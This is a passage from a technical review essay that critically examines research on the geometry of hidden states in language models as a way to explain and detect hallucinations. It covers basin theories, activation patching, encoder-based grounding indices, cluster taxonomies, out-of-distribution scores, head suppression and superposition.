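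Damirchi and colleagues tested which parts of the path mattered. An LSTM that saw every token at a single layer averaged 70.4 per cent, no better than the probe, so a more flexible classifier without the extra layers does not explain the gain. Discarding the order of the updates lowered the score by about 4 to 6 points. The results gave less support to their idea that updates are more informative than states. An LSTM trained on states transferred better than one trained on updates from ARC-Challenge (83.6 against 79.3 per cent), about equally well from an easier science set, and worse from a third dataset. The two inputs are nearly equivalent, since a token's state is the sum of its starting vector and its updates.

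The preprint concludes that valid reasoning has "geometric invariants", while the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 refers more cautiously to structural patterns. The experiments show that predictions based on several layers transfer better than predictions based on one. They do not show that the paths of wrong answers turn aside, because nobody has worked out which features of the path the LSTM uses. A truth direction that changed from layer to layer could also give a classifier that uses all the layers an advantage. Because the experimenters supplied every answer, the results may not extend to the model's own mistakes.

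Mir (2025), in *The Geometry of Truth: Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics*, claims that states for true statements converge on the truth as they pass through the layers, while states for hallucinations drift away from it. Mir ran true and false statements through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and averaged the states over tokens at each layer. Mir then trained a map to place these averages in the same space as a vector from a sentence encoder, pulling the two vectors together for true statements and pushing them apart for false ones. At the last layer, their average cosine similarity was 0.855 for true statements and −0.285 for false ones.

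The encoder's vector is called the ground truth, but it represents the same statement that GPT-2 read, whether true or false. All the information about truth comes from the labels, and the training was designed to produce the "drift". The two classes did not differ on measures that the training did not target. Both had an average speed of 0.263 and an average cosine between successive steps of 0.342. Mir reports an AUROC of 0.959 on 1,000 examples, which appear to include the 800 used for training. On the validation set, balanced accuracy was only about 0.73.

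### Hallucination basins

Cherukuri and Varshney hold that a hallucinating model's state falls into an attractor basin, where later layers erase what was specific to the question. Their reference state μ at each layer is the average state for uninformative contexts. They call a layer *f* radially contractive if it brings every state in a ball around μ closer to the next layer's reference state μ′ by at least a fixed proportion:

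|*f*(*h*) − μ′| ≤ α|*h* − μ|, with α < 1

Suppose a state enters a ball of radius *R* and the following layers all contract. After one layer, its distance from the reference state is at most α*R*. The state is still inside the ball, so the next layer reduces the distance again, to at most α²*R*, and after *k* layers it is at most α^*k* *R*. With a radius of 10 and α = 0.8, the distance after ten layers is at most about 1.1. States that entered the ball from different questions are then nearly identical, and so are the outputs they lead to.

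The derivation is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that layers contract. Cherukuri and Varshney try to derive this assumption for transformers by setting α = *L*(1 + *A* + *F*), where *A* and *F* limit how strongly the attention and feedforward updates respond to a change in the state, and *L* is the factor by which normalisation shrinks differences. They argue that a suitable ball makes α less than 1. But shrinking the ball need not reduce these constants enough. With *L* = 0.8 and *A* = *F* = 0.2, for example, α is 1.12 and differences can grow. The proof also assumes that the running sum itself is normalised after every layer. Llama and Qwen models, which supplied much of the data, normalise only the copy that each block reads, so the proof does not apply to them.

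A single basin also fits poorly with the variety of hallucinations. By definition, every state in a basin produces the same output distribution, whatever the context, so one basin can't produce both "Sydney" as a wrong answer about Australia and "Yangon" as a wrong answer about Myanmar. For common misconceptions, Cherukuri and Varshney allow several basins and prove that the hallucinated states divide among them. But any set of points can be divided among any set of centres by assigning each point to the nearest one. The theorem doesn't show that later layers pull states toward those centres.

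### What the basin experiments measured

Cherukuri and Varshney expected factual and hallucinated states to separate most clearly on questions with a single right answer, and to separate less clearly or overlap for summaries and misconceptions. Their detector averages the labelled examples of each kind of state, then compares a new state's distances to the two averages. The table gives its AUROC at the best layer for each combination.

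| Model | MuSiQue | HaluEval questions | TruthfulQA | FEVER | HaluEval summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.741 | 0.670 | 0.681 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.771 | 0.702 | 0.669 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.738 | 0.728 | 0.663 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.912 | 0.727 | 0.607 | 0.515 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.571 | 0.944 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | – | 0.704 | 0.939 | – | – |

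The four smaller models roughly follow the prediction, but the two larger ones show the opposite pattern, separating the misconceptions of TruthfulQA well and the single-answer questions of HaluEval poorly. The larger models had only 1,000 examples per dataset, but the gap on Llama 3.1 8B is too wide to dismiss as noise.

Even where the prediction succeeds, the detector doesn't test the theory. The theory centres the basin on the average state for uninformative contexts, but the detector uses the average of states already labelled as hallucinated. Comparing distances to two class averages is closely related to projecting onto the mean shift, and it would work just as well if false text differed from true text by a constant vector and no layer contracted the states.

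The most revealing results are the perfect scores on MuSiQue, where an AUROC of 1.000 means that the detector ranked every hallucinated test example above every factual one. It reached this score at layer 1 in the smallest Llama model and at layer 3 in the other two. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, which a model is unlikely to have done after a single round of attention. But an early layer can easily register an answer's last word, its punctuation or some of its phrasing. Although the paper describes the states as coming from autoregressive decoding, its prompt templates for MuSiQue and HaluEval questions already contain the answer. The paper also doesn't explain where the wrong answers for MuSiQue came from. Most likely, right and wrong answers differed in some surface feature that the detector picked up.

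A basin should also make hallucinated states cluster. On MuSiQue, factual states in the smallest Llama model had ten times the variance of hallucinated ones. This ratio ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 in three models on HaluEval questions, but was only 1.0 to 1.5 for summaries and TruthfulQA. Clustering fits the idea of a collapse, but wrong answers with more uniform wording would also produce it. The accompanying theorem doesn't predict how the ratio varies across tasks either. Its lower bound on the ratio rises with the number of valid answers, other things being equal, so the bound is lowest for single-answer questions, where the measured ratio was highest.

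Cherukuri and Varshney also claim causal evidence. When they moved factual states toward the average hallucinated state, the "probability of hallucination" rose more than when they moved states in random or orthogonal directions. According to the appendix, this probability is the score of a logistic classifier trained to tell the two classes of hidden state apart. Moving a state toward the average of one class will usually raise such a classifier's score for that class, whatever the model goes on to write. In some runs they changed the states while the model was generating text, but those runs used five prompts and were scored by the same classifier. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier responds to the direction between the averages, but not whether the model made more false statements.

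### One prompt with two outcomes

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, avoids several of these problems by studying answers that a model generates itself. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts, then sorted them into correct, hallucinated and other by searching for listed words. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For instance, completions of "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" named either Naypyidaw, the correct answer, or Yangon. Since both kinds of completion start from the same prompt, differences between prompts can't explain why some were correct and others hallucinated.

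According to the counts in the appendix, 12 of the 14 prompts with a false premise (such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe") had both outcomes, compared with 8 of the 22 about invented things (such as "the Krasnov Effect") and only 4 of the 14 plain factual prompts.

Akarlar then patched states between runs of the same prompt, just after the model sampled its first token. Copying a state from a hallucinated run into a correct one corrupted the answer in up to 87.5 per cent of trials, at layer 20. The reverse patch repaired the answer in at most 33.3 per cent, at layer 24, compared with 10.4 per cent of fresh runs that were correct without any patch. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

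The figures for single layers are unreliable, because each comes from 24 trials on eight prompts. The paper gives three different success rates for the same repair at layer 20: 20.8, 29.2 and 12.5 per cent. It also gives two corruption rates for that layer, 87.5 and 58.3 per cent. On average across all 28 layers, patching corrupted 68.5 per cent of correct runs and repaired 16.0 per cent of hallucinated ones. The standard deviations across layers were 9.1 and 6.5 points, which are smaller than the roughly 9.5 and 7.5 that random variation in samples of 24 would produce if every layer had the same effect.

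The layer should make little difference. Two runs of one prompt have identical states up to the first sampled token, so replacing the state at that token, at any layer, makes the next-token prediction match the other run's. The averages are a better guide than the peaks, and they still show a large asymmetry. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and asks for at least 100 trials per condition.

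### Two simpler readings of the asymmetry

The patched state already carries the first sampled token. At the end of the prompt, the hidden state is the same whether the run will produce "Naypyidaw" or "Yangon", and random sampling determines which word appears. The runs diverge at the next step because they now contain different words. Akarlar reports that the predicted distributions are identical before the first token and sharply different after it, and treats this as evidence of early commitment. But the experiment's design guarantees that the distributions start out identical and makes the later difference likely. Akarlar grants that the method measures the consequences of the divergence, not its mechanism.

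This also explains why repairs are rare. A patch from a correct run makes the model process one step as if the text contained "Naypyidaw". But the text still contains "Yangon", which the model attends to at every later step. Patching four steps in a row raised the repair rate from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent, which Akarlar attributes to the depth of the basin. However, four patches also supply information about four tokens of a correct answer, and the 12.5 per cent figure was the lowest of the three measurements at that layer.

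In earlier trials, Akarlar removed a "hallucination direction" from the states, but it returned within two or three steps. Akarlar takes this to mean that the basin pulls states back. The words already written would also bring the direction back, since removing it from the states leaves the text unchanged.

The persistence of the text explains why repairs are rare, but a correct run also keeps its correct first word, so persistence alone would make corruptions equally rare. Corruptions are more common than repairs because there are also more ways to be wrong than right. For the invented Krasnov Effect, a correct completion has to avoid treating the effect as real, while almost any fluent description of it is wrong. For the 27 prompts that produced both correct and hallucinated completions, the appendix lists 297 hallucinated completions, 175 correct ones and 68 that were neither. A disturbance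 that only made the model choose its continuation again would therefore corrupt more answers than it repaired.

Akarlar's comparison hides this because it sets both results against the 10.4 per cent of unpatched runs that came out correct. That baseline suits repairs, but corruption should be compared with the share of unpatched runs that came out wrong. That share is at most 89.6 per cent, and lower if some runs were neither correct nor wrong. An average corruption rate of 68.5 per cent is not obviously higher. The paper's controls, which patch in states from unrelated prompts or from other hallucinated runs, cover only repairs. Patching a state from an unrelated prompt into a correct run would show how much corruption comes from disturbance in general.

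One result does favour a specific effect. Patches from correct runs of the same prompt repaired 33.3 per cent of hallucinated runs at the best layer, against 12.5 per cent for patches from correct runs of other prompts. But the difference has a *p*-value of 0.056, and Akarlar did not correct for testing 28 layers. Even a real difference would only show that a state carries information about its own run. It would be evidence for a basin if a small push to a hallucinated run shrank as the computation continued, while an equal push to a correct run grew. Patching replaces the whole state, so it doesn't test this.

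Akarlar also argues that the prompt selects a basin before the model writes anything. A probe on the state at the end of the prompt predicted how often each prompt led to hallucination, with a correlation of 0.776. But within each type of prompt, the correlation was −0.05 for invented things, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for plain facts, none statistically significant. The probe had mostly learned to recognise the type of prompt. The correlation was already 0.621 at layer 0, which suggests much of the information comes from the words themselves.

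### Drift over longer texts

Other researchers follow states over many tokens, where an error might build up gradually. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, adding up to 15 rounds of extra context to questions from TruthfulQA. One version used relevant passages containing some subtle mistakes, and the other used distracting or misleading material. They measured drift as the cosine distance between the final state after each round and the state without added context. Hallucination and drift increased with the number of rounds and levelled off after five to seven. Wei and colleagues conclude that the drift contributes to the errors.

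Two quantities that both rise as a prompt gets longer will correlate even if neither affects the other. The share of answers classed as hallucinated also had little room to rise in the two Qwen and two Falcon models, where the detectors already classed 80 to 94 per cent of first-round answers that way. From round seven, the average similarity between answers and reference texts was identical to four decimal places across both Qwen models and the larger Falcon model. The three models would be unlikely to match this closely if the scores depended on their answers. The scoring procedure may have compared the shared context instead.

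They also describe a threshold of "attention-locking", after which hallucinations resist correction. One sign is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much attention patterns differ, levels off at about 0.69. With natural logarithms, its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693, so the levelling-off may mean only that the attention patterns no longer overlap.

When an error occurs in a chain of reasoning, the path may not have a single shape. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) looked for a truth signal in the sentences before the answer. A single linear probe gave noisy results, which the paper attributes to the mixture of tasks in a chain, such as making a plan and retrieving a fact. It concludes that the signal is strong but becomes linear only after the patterns for these tasks are separated. If so, a state that looks displaced for one step might be normal for another.

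### Basins for facts

Basins can also explain correct recall. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) hold that each fact a model has learned forms a basin, and that the model recalls the fact when its state converges on that basin. They distinguish two ways recall can fail. In basin competition, the context contradicts a stored fact and keeps the state from converging on the right basin. In basin absence, the model never learned the fact, so the state has no basin to converge on and drifts freely. In either case, the unembedding turns the final state into a confident prediction.

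To test this, they taught models artificial facts, each pairing an identifier with its own code. The facts were stored in adapters, small sets of weights added to an existing model, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had learned. They then measured the distance from the hidden state to the nearest memorised basin. It separated correct recall from hallucination much more cleanly than the entropy of the output, a standard measure of the model's uncertainty. A rule based on distance refused none of the correct answers, whereas one based on entropy had to refuse most of them. The separation also appeared for ordinary factual questions put to a model without adapters. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their hallucinations were confident.

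Liang and colleagues' account conflicts with the other two. They hold that when a model hallucinates an unlearned fact, its state is too far from every basin. For Cherukuri and Varshney, a hallucinated state is too close to a default centre, and for Akarlar it is trapped in a basin of its own. Awadhiya's *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* also treats correct answers as more stable, proposing that correct chains of mathematical reasoning occupy deep, wide basins, while hallucinations occupy sharp, unstable ones. But Awadhiya's basins are in the model's output distribution, not in the space of hidden states, so the agreement with Liang and colleagues is only an analogy.

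Liang and colleagues use artificial facts, so their labels depend on what the model learned rather than on how someone worded an answer. This gives them a firmer basis than the other basin accounts have. A large distance from every stored fact is still a detection result, however, and it would also occur if the model had no record to retrieve. Basin absence is therefore consistent with the rival view that the answer was missing. The hidden state's position can be measured, but there is no correct point from which it was displaced. Basin competition comes closer to a displacement, because a stored answer exists and the context moves the state away from it.

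## The view that wrong answers fall outside the region of sound ones

In Liang and colleagues' account, the hidden state behind an unlearned fact is too far from everything the model has stored. Other researchers generalise this idea and hold that sound answers occupy a region of some space, while wrong answers fall outside it or close to its edge. Such an account needs a way to draw the region, but it doesn't have to identify the exact point where a state should have been. Proposals differ on how to draw the region and on whether the space belongs to the model that made the error.

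### The plausibility region and its two indices

In the May 2026 version of *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín uses vectors from a sentence encoder, whereas his rotation study used hidden states. The encoder's vectors have length one, so each text is a point on a sphere, and the distance between two texts is the angle θ between their vectors.

Marín defines the plausibility region of a question as the set of vectors for answers that share vocabulary, named entities and sentence structure with sound answers. He distinguishes three types of hallucination. In Type I, unfaithfulness, the system is given a source text, but the answer's vector is closer to the question than to the source. In Type II, confabulation, the answer lies outside the plausibility region, for example because it invents an institution or a mechanism. In Type III, factual error within the frame, the answer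 lies inside the region but is false.

The Semantic Grounding Index is meant to detect Type I:

SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source)

A value above 1 means that the answer is closer to the source than to the question. The Directional Grounding Index is meant to detect Type II, and needs no source. It takes the step from the question's vector to the answer's vector and scales it to length one, giving δ. It also needs a set of questions with verified answers, whose steps are averaged and rescaled to give a reference direction μ:

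DGI = δ · μ

This is the cosine of the angle between the new step and the reference direction. A value well below the average for sound answers suggests a confabulation. A variant computes μ from only the 15 most similar questions.

For example, suppose the vectors lie on a circle, with the question "What is the capital of Australia?" at 0° and a source text naming Canberra at 60°. Suppose also that μ points in the same direction as the step from the question to "Canberra".

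| Answer | Position | Angle to question | Angle to source | SGI | DGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 45° | 45° | 15° | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| "Sydney" | 44° | 44° | 16° | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| A reply that restates the question | 20° | 20° | 40° | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| An invented story | −45° | 45° | 105° | 0.43 | −0.71 |

The step from 0° to a point at a positive angle *a* has the direction 90° + *a*/2. The steps to "Canberra" and "Sydney" point toward 112.5° and 112°, so the cosine of the angle between them is almost exactly 1. The step to the invented story points toward 247.5°, which is 135° away from μ. Both indices pick out the invented story, only the SGI clearly picks out the restated question, and neither picks out "Sydney".

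Neither index locates the boundary of the region. The DGI depends only on the direction of the step, so an answer could go much too far in the usual direction and still score well. It is also unclear why sound answers on different subjects should share a direction. Their steps may have little in common beyond the change from a question to a statement.

### What the encoder methods detected

Marín wanted false answers that no model had been instructed to write, so he had one person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, on nine subjects including programming, finance, medicine and geography. He paired each false answer with a verified one of similar length and counted how often the verified answer was closer to the question, which would happen half the time by chance.

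| Source of the false answers | Detection rate across four encoders |
|---|---|
| A person, 212 questions | 69–78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same 212 questions | 73–76% |
| HaluEval, a standard benchmark of machine-written falsehoods | 88–97% |

Marín attributes the high detection rate on HaluEval to traces that a model leaves when instructed to write something false. But Claude wrote under such an instruction too, and its answers were about as hard to detect as the person's, so something else about HaluEval must make its false answers easy to detect. With two of the encoders, the average cosine between HaluEval's correct and false answers was only about 0.11, which is surprisingly low for two answers to the same question.

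These rates also don't test the DGI, because they depend only on distance from the question, not direction. In the example above, "Canberra" and the invented story are equally far from the question, so distance alone could not separate them, although their DGI values are very different.

The best evidence for the taxonomy is that the detection rate was 56.9 per cent for answers that follow a template and 87.8 per cent for answers that explain a mechanism. A false answer about what GROUP BY does in the database language SQL might describe splitting a query across machines instead of grouping rows, but it would have the same structure and technical vocabulary as a correct answer. A false account of the gene-editing tool CRISPR might describe the repair of misfolded proteins, which brings in words from a neighbouring field and moves the answer's vector. The difference in detection rates fits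 the claim that an encoder registers unusual vocabulary rather than falsehood. However, the kind of answer varied with the subject, and one person wrote all the false answers, so other differences between subjects could have contributed.

Marín tested the DGI itself on three other datasets against an entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. On claims that experts had checked, the DGI's AUROC was about 0.70, which was 0.243 higher than the classifier's, but the classifier scored only 0.452. The two methods did about equally well on a second dataset, and the DGI did worse by 0.131 on a third, a set of biographies written by GPT-3. Marín attributes the loss to a mix of Type II and Type III errors in the biographies. That may be right, but he infers the mix from the dataset's annotation rules and the scores, not from labels for each type.

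The SGI averaged 1.18 for sound answers in HaluEval and 0.91 for hallucinated ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.805 over five encoders. Plain cosine similarity reached an AUROC of 0.941 with one of those encoders. Marín argues that the index is still useful because it shows whether an answer drew on the source or fell back on the question. His paired comparison on HaluEval casts doubt on this, because the false answers were farther from the question than the correct ones, by about 0.41 in cosine similarity with two of the same encoders. Their low SGI must therefore come mainly from their distance from the source, not from closeness to the question.

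*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) reports much poorer detection on HaluEval. Sinha scored answers by how far they departed from the retrieved documents, and set a threshold to catch about 95 per cent of hallucinations. When the false answers were answers to other questions, the method raised no false alarms. But it flagged every sound answer on HaluEval, and 88 per cent of sound answers on RAGTruth, which contains real model outputs. The average scores on HaluEval were 0.332 for hallucinated answers and 0.302 for sound ones. If the scores are roughly normal, this implies an AUROC of only about 0.56. A language model asked to judge the same answers caught 67 per cent of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the sound answers. Sinha estimates that the encoder-based scoring would wrongly flag about 78 per cent at the same catch rate.

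Sinha compared answers with documents, whereas Marín got 0.941 by comparing them with questions. If results on one benchmark depend this much on the text used for comparison, they are weak evidence that sound answers share a region.

### Why the account predicts that "Sydney" will escape

An encoder learns to place similar texts close together, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities and both have the right form to answer "What is the capital of Australia?", so they fall in the same region of plausible answers.

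Part of this prediction is true by definition. Type III errors are defined as those inside the region, so testing whether an answer is inside can't detect them. The empirical part, that angles can't separate sound answers from false ones within the region either, is less certain because truth and word statistics are not independent for well-known facts. For example, people write that Canberra is Australia's capital more often than they write that Sydney is, so an encoder that learns which words occur together might place "Canberra" slightly closer to the question.

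Marín tested the claim on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, each with a true answer and a common misconception. The DGI, with its reference direction computed from separate questions, had an AUROC of 0.535, no better than chance. Cosine similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.365, so the false answers tended to be closer to the question. Reversing that score would give 0.635. A logistic regression on the answers' vectors reached 0.731, so the vectors of true and false answers differ.

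Marín attributes these signals to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more cautious. If this is right, the answers don't share a frame as closely as Type III requires. Sentence pairs that differ only in one name would test the prediction better.

Even a perfect detector in this space would not explain how the error arose. A model that never learned Australia's capital and one that learned it but failed to retrieve it may both write "Sydney", and the encoder gives both answers the same vector.

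### Clusters in the vocabulary

*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, the first of three 2026 papers by Matic Korun, bases its regions on a model's own vocabulary. Korun sorted the token embeddings of each of 11 models into 40 clusters, then defined three types of failure. In drift to the centre, the context gives too little direction, and the model produces common, generic words, which have short vectors and little similarity to any cluster. In convergence on the wrong cluster, the model converges strongly on a group of related words that doesn't suit the context. In a coverage gap, the prompt combines ideas that never occurred together in training, and the result isn't close to any cluster.

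Korun first checked whether the clusters were real. In all 11 models, tokens were more similar to the centre of their own cluster than to the other centres, with average cosines of 0.50 and 0.29. But the clustering method assigns each token to the nearest centre, so this difference would appear even among points with no natural groups. Comparing tokens with each other instead of with the centres gave a weaker result that was often not statistically significant.

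"Sydney" doesn't clearly fit any of the three types. It isn't a generic word, and as an Australian city it probably belongs to the same cluster as "Canberra". *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* acknowledges that a token can fit its cluster well and still be false, because the statistics describe how embeddings are arranged, not whether a statement is true.

*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) tested the types by having GPT-2 continue 15 prompts for each by up to 60 tokens, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The prompts for drift gave almost no context ("The"). Those for the wrong cluster were ambiguous ("The bank announced record levels of"), and those for coverage gaps used obscure combinations of terms ("The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene").

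Only the coverage-gap prompts gave consistently different results, and they differed in vector length. The embeddings of the words GPT-2 chose were longer after these prompts, averaging 3.22 against 3.11 for each of the other two types. The increase was significant in 18 of the 20 runs relative to the wrong-cluster prompts and in 13 relative to the drift prompts. The final hidden states, in contrast, were shortest for coverage gaps in 19 runs, but the difference was significant in at most four. The wrong-cluster and drift prompts didn't separate from each other in either space, and similarity to cluster centres, on which the taxonomy is based, didn't consistently separate any of the types.

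Korun points out that the prompts' rare words could explain the result. Rare words tend to have longer embeddings, and a prompt full of them makes more rare words likely in the output. The experiment also had no labels to show whether the outputs were wrong, so it compares three kinds of prompt rather than three kinds of error. In the printed example, GPT-2 continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which is a sensible reading.

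The hidden states also did not clearly depart from a normal region. Even after the obscure prompts, their cosine similarity to the nearest cluster centre was above 0.99. However, nearly all GPT-2 states point in a similar direction, so any differences on this measure would be small. To correct for this, Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, subtracted the average state and rescaled the main directions to equal variance. With 30 prompts per type, the average similarity to the nearest centre was then 0.180 for the wrong-cluster prompts, 0.172 for drift and 0.168 for coverage gaps.

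This is the order the taxonomy predicts. But after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between wrong-cluster and coverage-gap prompts was significant in only 8 of 20 runs, and the difference between wrong-cluster and drift prompts in 3. Another measure separated drift from coverage gaps in 13 runs with the original 15 prompts, but in only one run with 30 prompts. Korun concludes that the earlier signal came from the particular prompts. Repeating the runs could not reveal this because every run used the same prompts.

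### The spread of repeated answers

Another way to locate the region is to ask a model the same question many times and see where its answers cluster. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters 200 questions about recurring events in 2020 and 2022. They sampled 150 answers per question from each model, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label them, and converted them to vectors with a sentence encoder. Claude's labels matched those of human annotators in 87.9 per cent of the 1,000 cases checked.

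Correct answers generally lay closer together than hallucinated ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The average distance between a correct and a hallucinated answer was only 1.13 times the average distance within the groups. Ricco and colleagues then projected the answers onto the direction given by Fisher's discriminant, which raised this ratio to 7.26. They fitted a separate direction for every model and question, and they appear to have calculated the ratio on the same answers they used for the fit. With no more than 150 points in 384 dimensions, a fitted direction can partly separate the groups even if the labels are arbitrary.

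The results on held-out answers are more informative. After training on two thirds of the answers to a question, the method classified the rest with 87.2 per cent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.907. Performance levelled off after about 50 labelled answers. These figures show that the separation is partly real, but the F1 score is less impressive than it looks. The two scores imply that the scored class made up at least about 62 per cent of the answers, so always choosing that class would give an F1 of about 0.77 or more.

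Correct answers may cluster more tightly only because there are more ways to be wrong than right. This possibility also complicates Akarlar's patching results. A model that always answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital would produce a tight cluster of false answers. Ricco and colleagues excluded such cases by studying only questions that a model had answered correctly several times.

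They conclude from the mixture of right and wrong answers that the models had the relevant knowledge but retrieved it unreliably. Their choice of questions makes this conclusion likely in advance and doesn't rule out guessing. If a question has only a few plausible answers, a model that picks among them at random will be right many times in 150 attempts.

*Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) measures the spread without labels. It links every pair of answers by their similarity in an encoder's space and calculates the entropy of the resulting graph, which is higher when the answers vary more. This method would also miss an error that the model makes consistently, because the entropy would be low.

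### Hallucination as out-of-distribution input

An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still choose one of the two when shown a car. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify such inputs. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, apply two of its methods to language models by treating each next token as a class. The methods use the answering model's final hidden states. The unembedding divides the space of these states into cells, which serve as the regions.

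One score measures how closely the state *z* points toward the unembedding vector *w* of the top-ranked token:

closeness = *w* · (*z* − μ) / |*z* − μ|

Here μ is an estimate of the average hidden state in training. The other score measures the distance to the boundary with each competing token *c*:

boundary distance = (top logit − logit of *c*) / (|*w* − *w*_c| |*z* − μ|)

Liu and colleagues average this distance over some or all of the competing tokens, then average both scores over the tokens of an answer. Low scores suggest a hallucination. The true average over the training data is hard to compute, so they take μ to be the point where the logits are most nearly equal. If the model's unembedding has no bias terms, that point is zero, and closeness is the top logit divided by the length of the state vector.

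Applied to the three states in the earlier Canberra example, the scores are as follows.

| Final state | Output | Closeness | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | "Canberra" | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| (0.5, 1) | "Sydney" | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| (2, 2.5) | "Sydney" | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The last state has lower scores than the correct one, so that error could be detected. But the error at (0.5, 1) has exactly the same scores as the correct answer, because both methods measure how decisively a state favours one token, relative to the state's length, whether or not that token is right.

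The experiments used answers the models generated themselves, which makes them more relevant to real errors than tests on supplied text. On three reasoning benchmarks, the boundary distance had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.72 to 0.78 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Perplexity, a standard measure based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.73 for Llama and 0.62 to 0.72 for Qwen. On TruthfulQA, the two new scores reached about 0.68, compared with 0.64 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues report that the advantage can shrink on datasets with very short answers, such as TriviaQA.

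These are moderate but useful improvements in measuring uncertainty. They don't show that hallucinated states lie outside the training distribution, because neither score compares a state with training data. Closeness scored 0.628 when Liu and colleagues estimated μ from hidden states on a benchmark's training questions, and 0.661 when they set μ to zero.

### Noise at right angles to the context

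Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise*, locate the departure in the vectors that attention heads add to the residual stream. They hold that sound updates stay aligned with the context, while hallucinations arise when some heads add components at right angles to it. In their example, they give the model a passage about a fictional company, "Banana Inc.", launching a "QuantumPhone", and without intervention it writes about Apple and the iPhone 15.

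Their method takes the hidden state entering a layer, normalises it and scales it to length one. This vector *c*, the context anchor, splits each head's output *o* into two parts:

aligned part = (*o* · *c*)*c*

orthogonal part = *o* − aligned part

For each head, they divide the length of the orthogonal part by the length of the whole output, giving a ratio ρ between 0 and 1. They then calculate *z*, the number of standard deviations by which a head's ρ exceeds the average for its layer, and multiply its orthogonal part by

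λ = 1 / (1 + exp(β(*z* − τ)))

The threshold τ sets how unusual a head must be before the method suppresses it, and β sets how sharply suppression begins. At the threshold, a head keeps half of its orthogonal part.

A single direction represents the context poorly. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, almost every vector is nearly orthogonal to any given one, and even a head output with a cosine of 0.3 to the anchor has a ρ of 0.95. A head that copies "Canberra" from an earlier sentence has to add something the current state lacks, so much of its output may also be orthogonal to the anchor. The anchor also includes whatever earlier layers have retrieved from the model's stored knowledge. If they have already retrieved "Apple", a head that copies "Banana" from the passage could be the outlier. Finally, ρ ignores sign, so a head whose output points directly opposite the anchor counts as perfectly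 aligned.

Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on the effects of the intervention, which were mixed. These are their scores for Llama-3-70B:

| Test | No intervention | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 77.45 | 85.77 |
| Questions with retrieved documents (NQ-Open) | 71.07 | 79.51 |
| Trivia without documents (TriviaQA) | 74.77 | 76.12 |
| Documents that contradict stored facts (NQ-Swap) | 76.11 | 75.33 |
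| Choosing the true answer (TruthfulQA) | 49.57 | 48.23 |

NQ-Swap is the test closest to the "Banana Inc." example, since the model must follow a document that conflicts with what it learned in training. Although Zhao and colleagues chose stricter settings for that kind of task, the score fell slightly on one model. It rose from 60.62 to 62.96 on the other, which has 8 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding, which compares the logits with and without the document, reached 84.70 and 74.21 on the two models. The gains on other tests show that suppressing unusual heads can help, but they don't show that those heads caused the hallucinations.

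*ROT* (2026) measures this more directly, though in a model that describes images. Across 3,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hidden states of hallucinated tokens had lower cosine similarity to both the text and the image context than those of factual tokens. This counts against the idea that such errors come simply from relying too heavily on the preceding text, since that should raise similarity to the text context. The result supports the claim that hallucinated states are farther from the context, but doesn't show that attention heads moved them there.

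## The view that errors come from features that overlap

The accounts so far explain errors by where a hidden state lies, while another view explains them by how the model has arranged its features. If two features have overlapping directions, a later layer can misread one as the other, even when the hidden state is correct.

### Superposition and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave this idea its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They assume that a hidden state is the sum of its active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space with *m* dimensions can fit only *m* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *m*, which makes superposition possible.

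To show this, they trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths *x* into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

rebuilt *x* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The columns of *W* are the feature directions, so the entries of *W*ᵀ*W* are the dot products between those directions. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually all active gave two of them a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Rare features can overlap in this way because they are seldom active together, and because the ReLU and a negative bias *b* remove most of the false signal that one feature causes in another.

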